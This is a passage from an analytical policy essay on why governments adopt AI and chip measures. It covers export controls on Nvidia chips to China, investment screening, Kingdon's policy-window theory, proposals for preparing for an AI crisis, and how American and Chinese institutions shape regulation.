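where *N* is the country's net gain from the control, *L* is the loss to the companies that oppose it, *D* is the gain to domestic companies that organise in its favour, and *P* is any compensation that taxpayers give the losers. The weight *a* is how much officials value a dollar of national gain compared with a dollar's worth of organised support. In the example *N* is $5 billion and *L* is $10 billion. If *a* is 1.5, the left side is 7.5 and the control fails, although the country would gain from it. It passes if $4 billion of the benefit goes to domestic competitors who lobby for it, since the right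 side falls to 6. A subsidy of $3 billion to the losers would also be enough.

This view predicts that controls pass when the industry is divided, when domestic rivals gain, or when the government compensates the companies that lose. The strongest evidence against it would be a government regularly imposing heavy costs on a united, well-organised industry and offering nothing in return.

The chip industry's history shows how much its position depends on whether the other country is a competitor or a customer. In the 1980s, American chipmakers took a leading role in the trade conflict with Japan, whose companies competed with them. China was mainly a customer, and Bown describes a "reluctant" industry that the government drew into a conflict that wasn't its own. The second view explains both attitudes well, but the industry got its way only in the conflict with Japan.

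### Investment screening tightened over the companies' objections

Rich countries' rules on foreign takeovers are a good test of this view because powerful companies opposed them and lost. Li reports in *Technological Interdependence and National Security-Related Investment Restrictions* that members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted about three new screening rules or major amendments a year between 2000 and 2012, and 9.2 a year after 2013. The caseload of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies, rose from 64 in 2014 to 272 in 2021. Google, Facebook, IBM, Intel and Qualcomm all lobbied against a 2018 bill to widen the committee's powers. General Electric spent $32.94 million on lobbying between 2017 and 2020, partly to limit those powers.

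Li argues that governments restrict investment in companies that control technology a rival needs. CFIUS doesn't publish its cases, so Li assembled 700 of them from company filings, news reports and law firms' notes. Li measured dependence using about 188,000 patent licences and transfers between Chinese and American firms. An American company scored highly if the most innovative Chinese firms used its patents. When a Chinese buyer bid for an American company, the chance of a CFIUS review was 51 percent if the company had no such dealings and 99 percent if it had the highest score. Larger companies, which ought to be the best at lobbying, were if anything more likely to face a review.

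Li also found that companies with little exposure to government were 8 percent more likely to face review than those with median exposure, and argues that officials invoke national security when they have no other leverage over a company. But Li measured exposure rather indirectly, as the share of a company's calls with investors that dealt with political risk.

Missing data cut the sample from 337 deals to 121 for the dependence estimate and 81 for the models with every variable. The outcome is also whether a deal was reviewed, not whether it was blocked, and companies usually start the review themselves by filing a notice. Some of the difference may therefore reflect the caution of lawyers at companies with valuable patents, and not only officials' priorities.

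Li compares two cases in more detail. In 2016 Lattice, an American designer of programmable chips, accepted a $1.3 billion offer from Canyon Bridge, a Chinese-backed fund, at a 30 percent premium. Lattice lobbied four times in 2017, spent over $120,000 and offered to double its workforce, but Trump blocked the sale. Kopin, which made displays for the US military, sold about 10 percent of its shares to a Chinese company with no sign of a CFIUS review. Li attributes the difference to Lattice's central place in the patent network. A simpler explanation is that Canyon Bridge sought the whole company. Li points out that the law let CFIUS examine small stakes too, but officials may still have worried less about them.

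This evidence fits the rivalry view better than the industry view, but it doesn't show how much lobbying softened the rules that companies failed to stop. In *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)*, Eldes, Lee and Osgood (2025) studied companies' requests for relief during the trade war with China and found that lobbying worked for big companies. Granting relief spares one company while keeping the policy in place, so big companies may be much better at winning exceptions than at preventing rules.

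### Chip companies' attitudes in 2022

An obvious possible split in the American chip industry was between companies that make chips in their own factories, such as Intel, and those that only design chips and pay a manufacturer to make them, such as Nvidia. On 9 August 2022 President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which offered $52 billion in subsidies and more than $24 billion in tax credits for making and researching chips in the United States. The first big export controls on chips followed two months later.

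Leung (2023), in *American Firm Response to U.S.-China Technological Competition*, tested whether the companies that could claim this money were less troubled by the conflict. The study covered 145 financial reports from 2022 and 2023 by the 30 largest American chip companies. Companies that only design chips earned an average of 48 percent of their revenue in China, and those with factories earned 26 percent. Leung checked which words appeared around "China", using a method that represents words as lists of numbers and gives similar numbers to words used in similar contexts. Companies with factories used fewer words linked to risk and harm, and the difference was largest for those that had also announced new American plants.

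Leung found no clear difference between the two groups' views on export controls themselves, which both seem to have disliked. The subsidies may have made some companies less worried about losing Chinese business, but the study offers no evidence that they won support for controls. The subsidies also did little for Nvidia, which had no factories to expand. Companies write financial reports for investors, under rules against misleading them, so the reports are an imperfect guide to what a company tells a senator in private.

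The chip sector's lobbying spending rose from $36 million in 2020 to $59 million in 2022, much of it to win the subsidies. Nvidia barely took part, which was an expensive mistake if the second view is right. Leung found that its only lobbying disclosure in recent years was for $90,000, at the end of 2022, after the first controls had restricted its best chips.

More lobbying might not have helped in Congress. In another paper, Leung found that companies complaining of discrimination or stolen designs in China made the legislators they lobbied more critical of trade. Lobbying by companies that profited from China did not reduce the criticism or win trade more defenders. If that is right, a company like Nvidia has a better chance with the president than with Congress.

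### The H20, April to August 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to the company's filing, reproduced by TipRanks, the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. One group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* argued that this had already happened. It said that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, was running H20s at a site for training a large model, which probably broke the existing limits on chips in supercomputers.

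Nvidia first expected to lose $5.5 billion on unsold chips and orders it could not cancel. Nvidia (2025) later put the charge at $4.5 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion. The losses on this one product were large, but the company's total revenue that quarter was $44.1 billion, 69 percent more than a year earlier.

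The government had imposed a multibillion-dollar loss on one of the country's most valuable companies without compensation, which we would not expect if the affected industry decides what passes. Defenders of this view can point out that the industry had been quiet. When the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company proposed giving China access to leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

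Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then lobbied Trump in person, and that summer the administration agreed to allow the sales. Phenomenal World credits Huang's lobbying for the reversal. Under the August arrangement, the government was to receive 15 percent of the proceeds. If Nvidia had gone back to selling $4.6 billion of H20s a quarter, the government's quarterly share would have been about $690 million.

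Such a fee is hard to defend on security grounds, since a chip does the same work in a Chinese data centre whether or not the US Treasury received a share of its price. It makes more sense as a deal between the government and a company that would rather keep 85 percent of the proceeds than lose the sale.

### Whether sales keep China dependent

Huang argued that the sales were also good for American security. If Chinese developers build their systems on Nvidia's chips and the software that runs on them, they will find it hard to switch, and the United States will keep some influence over their industry. If they can't buy Nvidia's chips, they will buy from Chinese companies, which will use the revenue to improve. Huang had made the second point for years, as Fortune (2025) reported. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our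 country". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, shared much of this view.

Their case gained some support in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Phenomenal World concludes that the controls were failing whether DeepSeek had managed without the best chips or had obtained them despite the controls. That conclusion goes too far, because neither possibility shows how much better Chinese models would have been with an unlimited supply of those chips.

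Security experts, including former officials from Trump's first administration, wrote to Lutnick that selling the H20 was "a strategic misstep" that endangered America's economic and military lead in AI. The H20 was well behind the best chips for training models but very good at inference, which is running a trained model to answer requests. The dependence argument can also be challenged with Hirschman's point that buyers who fear a cut-off turn to other suppliers.

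A related dispute is whether the controls harm American companies. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argued that controls reduce chipmakers' revenue, and therefore their research and employment, and that the government should keep controls to a minimum. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined 30 companies and found no substantial evidence of harm. Nvidia grew in the quarter when it took the H20 charge, which suggests that lost Chinese sales did not leave it short of money for research, though ITIF is also concerned about growth over many years.

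### The H200 and Beijing's answer

Lutnick soon damaged the policy by telling CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and everything built on them. Talk of addiction recalls the opium that Britain forced China to import in the nineteenth century. According to Phenomenal World, Chinese officials were so angry that they told developers not to buy H20s, and a few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

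The remark can't be the whole explanation, because Beijing kept restricting purchases long after it. News reports give other reasons for China to refuse what Huang and Lutnick were offering. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) attributes the limits on the H200 to a wish to depend less on American technology. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that officials also wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and were concerned about cybersecurity.

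Trump announced the approval of H200 sales on 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after meeting President Xi in Busan and after months of lobbying by Huang. Two days later, technology executives pressed Trump at the White House for more chip exports. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) called this effort successful, but the meeting came too late to have caused the announcement. In January, BIS moved to case-by-case review and the 25 percent tariff replaced the earlier share of revenue. Nvidia received licences in May.

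Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, or up to a million in total. In July Beijing was considering allowing them fewer than 200,000 in total. Companies had to say how many they wanted and why. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers caught up. The first deliveries came in August, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

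Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. By then, China's government had become more restrictive of sales than the American government. Beijing let Chinese companies buy enough chips to relieve a shortage and reserved the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers, whereas the dependence argument was based on the assumption that the companies would choose their own chips.

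### Lobbying or bargaining with China

The president may have relaxed the controls to get something from China, and Huang's lobbying may have made little difference. When the administration reversed itself on the H20, some supporters of a hard line on China assumed that it wanted concessions in the coming trade talks. News reports have described the H200 arrangement both as an agreement negotiated by Washington and Beijing (AsiaOne) and as a deal between Huang and Trump (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

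Democratic senators made both accusations at a news conference during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported. Chuck Schumer, their leader, said Trump had "negotiated away our export controls" to the Chinese. Elizabeth Warren objected to Huang's influence and wanted him "nowhere near the negotiating table". The White House replied that it ran the most rigorous export controls in modern history.

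The timing can't show whether the lobbying or the talks led to the sales, because both took place in the same months. The terms are better evidence. In both deals the government took its payment from Nvidia, first 15 percent of the proceeds and then a 25 percent tariff. If the sales were a concession to China, one would expect the payment to come mainly from China, perhaps as rare earths or farm purchases. China did make such promises in Busan, but no published term ties them to the H200.

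Beijing's reluctance to buy also counts against the bargaining explanation, since a concession the other side hardly uses is worth little in a negotiation. Beijing may have refused the H20 to get a better chip, and if so it succeeded. But it kept limiting imports after Washington approved the H200, and Washington issued the licences anyway. Lobbying explains this more easily, because Nvidia wanted the licences whatever Beijing did.

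The choice of product is harder to interpret. China needs foreign chipmaking machines to become self-sufficient, so its negotiators had a strong reason to ask for them. Washington instead relaxed the controls on Nvidia's chips and kept those on the machines. That is consistent with lobbying by Nvidia, but American toolmakers had also lost sales and complained, and they got nothing comparable. Industry pressure alone cannot explain why Nvidia succeeded and the toolmakers did not, although Huang's access to the president might.

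Better evidence could come from the negotiations. Records showing that Chinese officials had asked for the H200, and what they gave in return, would support the bargaining explanation. So would a decision to cancel Nvidia's licences after China broke a promise on trade. The lobbying explanation would be stronger if the administration relaxed controls for a company that had lobbied for the change, and did so while no talks with China were under way. It would also be stronger if the administration kept Nvidia's licences in force after talks collapsed.

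From what is known so far, the truce with China probably made the H200 decision possible, and Nvidia's lobbying better explains which chip the decision covered and who paid.

Neither explanation fits November 2026 well. BIS issued its remote-access rule on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump neither held the rule back nor traded it away there, as a president who treated controls as bargaining material might have done. The talks produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The rule could still become a bargaining chip later, as the Affiliates Rule did.

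The Treasury and the National Security Council probably took more than a week to write the rule. Huang, Nvidia's best advocate, had resigned only the week before it appeared, so his departure probably doesn't explain why the controls tightened. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason, and Washington had not withdrawn its approval.

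## The third view: a shock opens the way for proposals already written

Rivalry and lobbying can both explain why a government might want a measure, but neither explains its timing well, as with the chip rule of October 2022. According to the third view, a government acts when a shock makes a problem hard to ignore and somebody has already written a response. Proposals go unused until a shock draws public attention to the problem, and if none is ready by then, that attention fades before officials agree on anything.

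### Three streams and somebody to join them

The political scientist John Kingdon set out this theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after nearly 250 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He built on the "garbage can" model of 1972, in which organisations contain "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer" (quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, 2026). People often have a remedy they like and wait for a problem that suits it.

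Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition they had put up with as something the government should fix. New statistics, the failure of an existing programme or a sudden event can cause this change. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years. Most proposals fail because they have to be workable, affordable and acceptable to decision-makers (Schiff 2023, *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*). The political stream consists of the public mood, pressure from organised groups and who holds office.

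A policy window is a limited period in which officials can adopt a proposal that was previously stuck. To use the window, someone must persuade officials that the proposal addresses the problem at hand and that political conditions favour it. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs, and they can be legislators, civil servants, lobbyists or academics. Some windows open on a schedule, for example after an election or when Congress takes up the annual defence act, while others open without warning.

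Early drafting matters because attention usually fades faster than people can write laws. If a proposal takes *d* months to work out, its supporters began *h* months before the window opened, and the window lasts *w* months, they will be ready in time only if

*d* − *h* ≤ *w*

Suppose a law on reporting AI accidents takes twelve months to work out, and legislators stay interested for four months after an accident. Supporters who start on the day of the accident will finish eight months too late. To finish in time, they would have to start at least eight months before it. Legislators can also pass a half-finished law, so poor preparation may lead to a bad law or to none.

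Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for disasters, powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. Birkland (2018) considers that too broad and defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. People who write about AI often call such an event a "warning shot". In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) argues that most focusing events change which issues dominate a field, but that organised groups then fight to widen the issue or contain it. An event can lead to legislation when the groundwork exists. Congress had argued over liability for oil spills since the 1970s, and it passed a law seventeen months after the tanker *Exxon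 Valdez* ran aground in March 1989.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), explain why so little happens between such moments. A small circle of specialists usually controls an issue, helped by a public image of the issue that makes their control look sensible. Such a circle controlled American nuclear power while people associated it with cheap energy. Once people associated it with danger, opponents took the issue to courts, state regulators and other committees of Congress, and the specialists lost control. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, in which a burst of change interrupts a long period of stability and a new arrangement then settles in. A disaster can start the burst, but so can a slower change in the issue's image.

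Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that Kingdon's concepts fit most situations and that most scholars use them superficially. One can find an event, an old draft and a persistent advocate behind almost any new law. The third view is therefore testable only if it includes two stronger claims: that the measure a government adopts closely resembles something written before the shock, and that similar shocks lead to little where nobody had a draft. It would be weakened if governments regularly adopted major AI measures with no shock or change in politics beforehand, or if shocks led to such measures just as often where no draft existed.

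### What officials noticed before and after ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, accidents and scandals involving AI made little impression on American officials. Schiff studied 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had collected as central to its AI strategy. Across about 2,300 pages, Schiff labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the events, problems and solutions they mentioned. Nearly 96 percent of the focusing events were economic, technical or geopolitical. Only 10 documents mentioned a scandal, a disaster or a protest, although by then the press had covered wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition and crashes of self-driving cars. The most commonly mentioned problem was that the country might fail to realise AI's benefits.

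Fifty-seven of the documents discussed ethics, but ethics was the leading theme in only 12, while innovation led in 40. Schiff suggests that some ethical proposals went further than American policymakers would accept, that nobody knew how to carry out others, and that few agencies saw such proposals as their job. In Kingdon's terms, officials had heard of the problems but lacked proposals they could use. Geopolitics was the leading theme in just four documents, fewer than a supporter of the rivalry view might expect.

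Schiff did all the labelling alone and used a looser definition of focusing event than Birkland's. The documents came mainly from the executive branch and show what officials discussed, which may differ from what led them to act.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had a much larger effect, especially in Britain. The British government had planned to let existing regulators supervise uses of AI with a light touch and leave the underlying technology alone, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025), a policy analysis that emphasises the role of ideas, found that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. The government used similar language in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which called ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity".

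Kingdon's three streams are easy to find in the British case. In May 2023 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, discussed the risk of human extinction and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. A House of Lords committee had raised the same idea in 2018. Sunak wanted a global role for Britain and announced the summit in June. The government also refocused an existing AI taskforce on safety, and by November it had an AI Safety Institute.

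Binding rules on the development of frontier models did not follow. The institute exists by ministerial decision, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the institute's mandate changed twice in fifteen months. The institute cannot make a company disclose information, alter a model or withhold one from release. The government elected in 2024 promised legislation but then focused on attracting American investment.

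The third view explains this outcome quite well, since the summit was an old idea that needed no legislation. But the industry view explains it too, because the company heads who proposed a summit had much less to fear from one than from a licensing law. The British case also shows that a shock need not be a disaster. ChatGPT's demonstration of what AI could do was enough to produce a summit and an institute, though perhaps not enough to produce a statute.

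### Three crises outside AI

Some people argue that governments should prepare now for an AI crisis. The fullest version of their case comes from the London think tank Chatham House. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules on frontier AI are close to impossible at present and that a crisis may make them possible. They call planning for a crisis "second-best" to agreeing on rules in advance. They used published research and interviews to study three earlier crises, which they chose because the responses differed.

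In the financial crisis of 2007–08, more than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared and banks failed in many countries at once. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and legal powers to lend, issue guarantees and rescue banks. The G20 group of large economies became the main forum for coordination, and governments turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into a stronger Financial Stability Board. New rules on bank capital followed. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the speed of the response to four conditions: the major economies suffered together, experts understood the cause, institutions already existed, and a few officials could act without the usual vetoes. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules.

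WannaCry was malicious software that locked computers and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, although Microsoft had published a fix two months before the attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new but had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response. The government later centralised its handling of cyber emergencies. Little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan.

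COVID-19 was by far the deadliest of the three, with more than 7 million recorded deaths and an estimated 19 to 36 million total excess deaths, but it produced the weakest international response. Governments disagreed about the origin of the virus, competed for vaccines and distrusted one another's experts, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything. The later Pandemic Agreement is non-binding or silent on several critical points.

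Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that crisis responses work best when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. The pandemic complicates that conclusion. The World Health Organization had existed since 1948 and had an emergency committee and a procedure for declaring emergencies. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index had ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, and both then suffered heavy losses. An institution evidently also needs authority and public trust, which are harder to establish in advance than an office and a plan.

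Nuclear accidents raise a similar doubt. After Chernobyl in 1986, governments adopted two binding conventions within five months through the International Atomic Energy Agency. After Fukushima in 2011, an accident with the same severity rating, the agency produced only a non-binding action plan. Chernobyl's fallout had crossed many borders at a time when no treaty required a country to warn its neighbours, but such a treaty existed by 2011.

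Three cases chosen for their variety can suggest conditions for success but can't test them. The cases also mainly concern international cooperation, which is harder than most of the measures governments have adopted on AI. A single government can tighten an export control or create a testing office without its rivals' agreement. WannaCry is probably the closest precedent for such measures, and it was a fairly small crisis that was still enough to change domestic policy.

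### What preparation consists of

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing a draft before a crisis, with a fixed core of obligations and enforcement, and other parts that officials can add or remove to suit the circumstances. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post on how advocates could influence the response to an AI crisis, gabsherm adds that a proposal should be short enough to anchor a negotiation and that officials should have seen it beforehand. One of gabsherm's examples is the American bank rescue of 2008, whose terms came largely from a short Treasury proposal. The rescue also shows that a draft can start a negotiation without determining its outcome. The House of Representatives rejected the first bill, and Congress then passed a far longer one with oversight that the Treasury had not requested.

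A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that gives officials temporary powers when an event meets it. They might be able to demand data from a developer or restrict how a system operates, subject to court review. Wilkinson and colleagues propose making the national AI safety and security institutes responsible for using those powers, with money and a formal role in emergencies. This would be a large change, since the British institute lacks powers. The staff would practise with simulated crises, and developers would build in ways to shut a system down quickly.

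Supporters also need allies in the legislature. Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to study cyber defence, and its members included four serving legislators. It published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies entered American government networks through a supplier's software. According to gabsherm, a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents drew heavily on those recommendations, and the government carried out about 80 percent of them within five years. The law passed about fifteen months after the hack became public, but a ransomware attack had also shut a major fuel pipeline in 2021, so it is unclear which shock mattered more.

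gabsherm acknowledges that the proposals behind the bank rescue, the cyber law and the surveillance powers passed after 11 September 2001 all came through relationships inside government. They are weaker evidence that outside advocates can do the same. Companies may be better placed to try, since more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists work on AI.

### Whether a useful shock will come

Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, accepts that shocks can change policy but thinks that AI advocates rely on them far too much. One reason is that the right kind of shock may never come. If developers' safeguards stop casual troublemakers, the first serious misuse may come from a determined group that gets around the safeguards and does enormous damage, without the smaller disasters that might have served as a warning. Near misses rarely make national news, and job losses could spread so gradually that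 no single month stands out.

The planners can reply that a draft takes little work and can be kept until it is needed. Diplomats had a text for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before governments were willing to adopt it in 2016. Leicht also seems too pessimistic about whether events that harm nobody can prompt action. Britain acted in 2023 because of a product release, and in June 2026 BIS ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users without citing any harm its models had done. But the executive could take both measures alone, and a legislature may need a bigger shock. The planners have no good answer for gradual job losses, because they designed their triggers for emergencies.

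Leicht next objects that people may not recognise AI as the cause until it's too late to matter politically. A cyberattack planned with AI could look like the work of unusually good hackers, and the government would then tighten network security without regulating the models. Serious discussion of whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory began only years into the pandemic, when most people wanted to stop thinking about the pandemic. The planners' own evidence supports Leicht on this point, since Wilkinson and colleagues blame disputes over the virus's origin for much of the failure to cooperate.

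Both sides recommend investing in faster detection, which should help when the attacker used a company's online service, because the company can search its records. It will help much less when the attacker ran a downloaded model on private computers. Officials could write a trigger that depends only on the damage, but they would struggle to justify restricting AI before anyone had shown that AI was involved.

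A shock could also draw attention to the wrong issue. Leicht's examples are a faked video that moves the stock market and a wave of layoffs, which would put unions and employers in charge of a debate that specialists in frontier AI now dominate. Birkland likewise doubts that events reliably lead to policies for the "real" problem. Modular drafts partly answer this concern, as does the history of the surveillance powers, which officials had wanted before the attacks that got them passed. But that history shows only that a prepared proposal can pass after a loosely related event, not that the proposal will do any good. Leicht proposes forming alliances now with unions, AI ethicists and others whose issue might come up first.

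Finally, Leicht thinks a shock may work only once. After the first AI crisis, politicians will have taken positions and passed laws, so they will be harder to persuade when a later, more relevant crisis comes. France similarly responded to Germany's rearmament in the 1930s by strengthening the Maginot Line, and in 1940 the German army went round it. Baumgartner and Jones's theory gives Leicht's view some support, because it holds that a new arrangement resists change as the old one did.

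Nuclear safety is a counterexample. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and after Chernobyl the world's operators copied it. The first response made the second easier because both accidents concerned the safe running of reactors. By contrast, a law against faked videos would give officials much less to build on if the next crisis involved an AI-designed virus.

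### Acting before any signal

Even a well-prepared government could get its warning too late. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments may lose the means to restrain AI before they decide to do so. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

The argument is that governments wanting to stop the most dangerous models would need to stop them from being trained. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but a few chips can run it afterwards. Barnett proposes banning training runs above a set amount of computation, gathering large groups of chips in monitored data centres and letting rival states verify compliance.

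That plan gets harder to carry out as chips spread and training methods improve. Better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years at the low rate, and only one at the high rate. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make restraint harder and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the release of a dangerous model. A developer that deleted such a model could not prove to other countries that no copies remained.

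Nobody knows where the point of no return is. Researchers don't know how many untracked chips would be too many, and they don't know what a model will be able to do until they train it. Barnett therefore wants governments to act early by tracking chips, keeping the chip supply chain concentrated, developing ways to monitor how chips are used, requiring developers to report what their models can do, and talking to rivals.

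Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to invest in monitoring and shutdown tools before a crisis, so the two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. They disagree about how much can wait until a crisis. A treaty can be drafted years before it is needed, but it is of little use if the chips it covers have by then gone to places where inspectors can't find them.

Barnett's case depends heavily on how much restraint a government might want. Barnett concedes that a government content with liability rules or company reports would need far fewer of these measures. Barnett also calls the present costs relatively small without estimating them, although the proposals include limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and requiring chips to verify their location in order to work. If no signal can show when it's too late to act, governments also can't tell how early to begin,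 so the argument could justify almost any precaution at almost any date.

Kingdon's theory suggests that Barnett's proposals will struggle as long as most officials don't see the problem they address. But some of the proposals also serve other purposes. Officials who worry about China already want to catch chip smugglers and keep chipmaking machines in friendly countries, so those measures could pass without an AI disaster.

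## The fourth view: legal powers and institutions decide what is possible

The fourth view is that governments tend to use the measures their own laws make easy, even where another measure would suit the problem better. A proposal that has been drafted over years can fail even after the right shock because none of its supporters has the legal power to adopt it.

Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) make this argument about advanced chips in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*. They accept that rivalry drives the United States, China and the European Union, all of which want to depend less on foreign technology. But they argue that rivalry doesn't explain why Washington relies mainly on export controls, Beijing on state investment, and Europe on national measures that Brussels tries to coordinate. The article builds on Aaron Friedberg's argument that, during the Cold War, American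 distrust of a powerful state ruled out some policies strategists might have wanted.

| | Institutional features | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Broad presidential power over foreign trade; strong corporate lobbying; a preference for free markets | Export controls, investment restrictions | Lasting subsidies, new statutory powers |
| China | Party control of ministries, local governments and companies; no independent courts to check regulators | State investment, binding rules, control of minerals | Noticing and correcting mistakes, preventing corruption |
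| European Union | Power over the common market in Brussels; power over national security in 27 capitals | Market rules | Common export controls, investment screening, large subsidies |

Institutions affected who paid for chip subsidies and how hard the money was to raise, but they did not stop the US, the EU or China from subsidising chips. The CHIPS Act of August 2022 needed approval from Congress, where Republicans tried to tie it to other spending decisions, Democrats wanted recipients to provide child care, and members sought money for their own districts. BIS needed no vote for the chip export rule it issued two months later. The EU announced €43 billion for chips, but only €3.3 billion of it came from the EU's own budget. China's state chip fund raised $47.5 billion in a single round in 2024, with money from the finance ministry, city governments and six state-owned banks.

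### The United States

Bradford and colleagues argue that the main limits on a president's use of export controls are political rather than legal. Besides the 2018 export control act, presidents can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets them regulate many kinds of transactions with foreigners after declaring an emergency.

The restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology show how emergency powers let a president act without a new law. In 2022 members of Congress proposed a government review of such investments across many critical sectors. The US Chamber of Commerce and the US-China Business Council objected, and Congress did not pass the bill. President Biden used his emergency powers to order restrictions in 2023, but they covered only chips, quantum technology and AI.

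The industry view can also explain this case, since lobbyists helped to stop the bill. Bradford and colleagues treat lobbying as one of the American institutions, so their theory is harder to distinguish from the industry view. But the legal route affects what lobbyists can achieve. A company can stop a bill by winning over only one of the bodies that must approve it, and to escape an existing control it has to persuade only the administration, as Nvidia did.

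The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives presidents some power over products sold to Americans. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs, in an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The act does not give presidents a general power to approve or withdraw AI models.

The June 2026 order to Anthropic is probably the best evidence for the fourth view. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the government was worried about a possible "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards against use in cyberattacks. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, so keeping foreigners out was an odd remedy. It makes more sense if it was the remedy officials had the power to order. The export control fits the problem better if officials mainly feared foreign intelligence services, although it also covered allies'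 citizens.

A government can also have legal powers that it lacks the capacity to use. Bradford and colleagues argue that BIS lacks the resources for its larger role in national security, and that consultation between departments slows new controls and gives lobbyists time to influence them. They expect the United States to keep export controls for a long time but enforce them poorly.

### China

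China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can issue binding rules without waiting for a statute. Its first rules on AI, in 2021, covered the algorithms that recommend content. They required providers to file details with the regulator if their algorithms could influence public opinion, and included protections for children and for workers managed by software. Rules on "deep synthesis", which includes faked video and audio, followed in 2022.

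The 2023 rules on generative AI created the present system of review before release. A developer tests its own model and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, which checks them before the central office decides. A technical standard from February 2024 set out what the tests involve:

- Developers check samples of their training data and reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful.
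- They keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it ought to answer.

Products must display their filing numbers, and the regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist a provider. Hundreds of models have gone through the process, but the tests were designed largely to control models' output, including on politics. A model could pass them and still be good at finding weaknesses in computer networks, the ability that worried American officials in June 2026.

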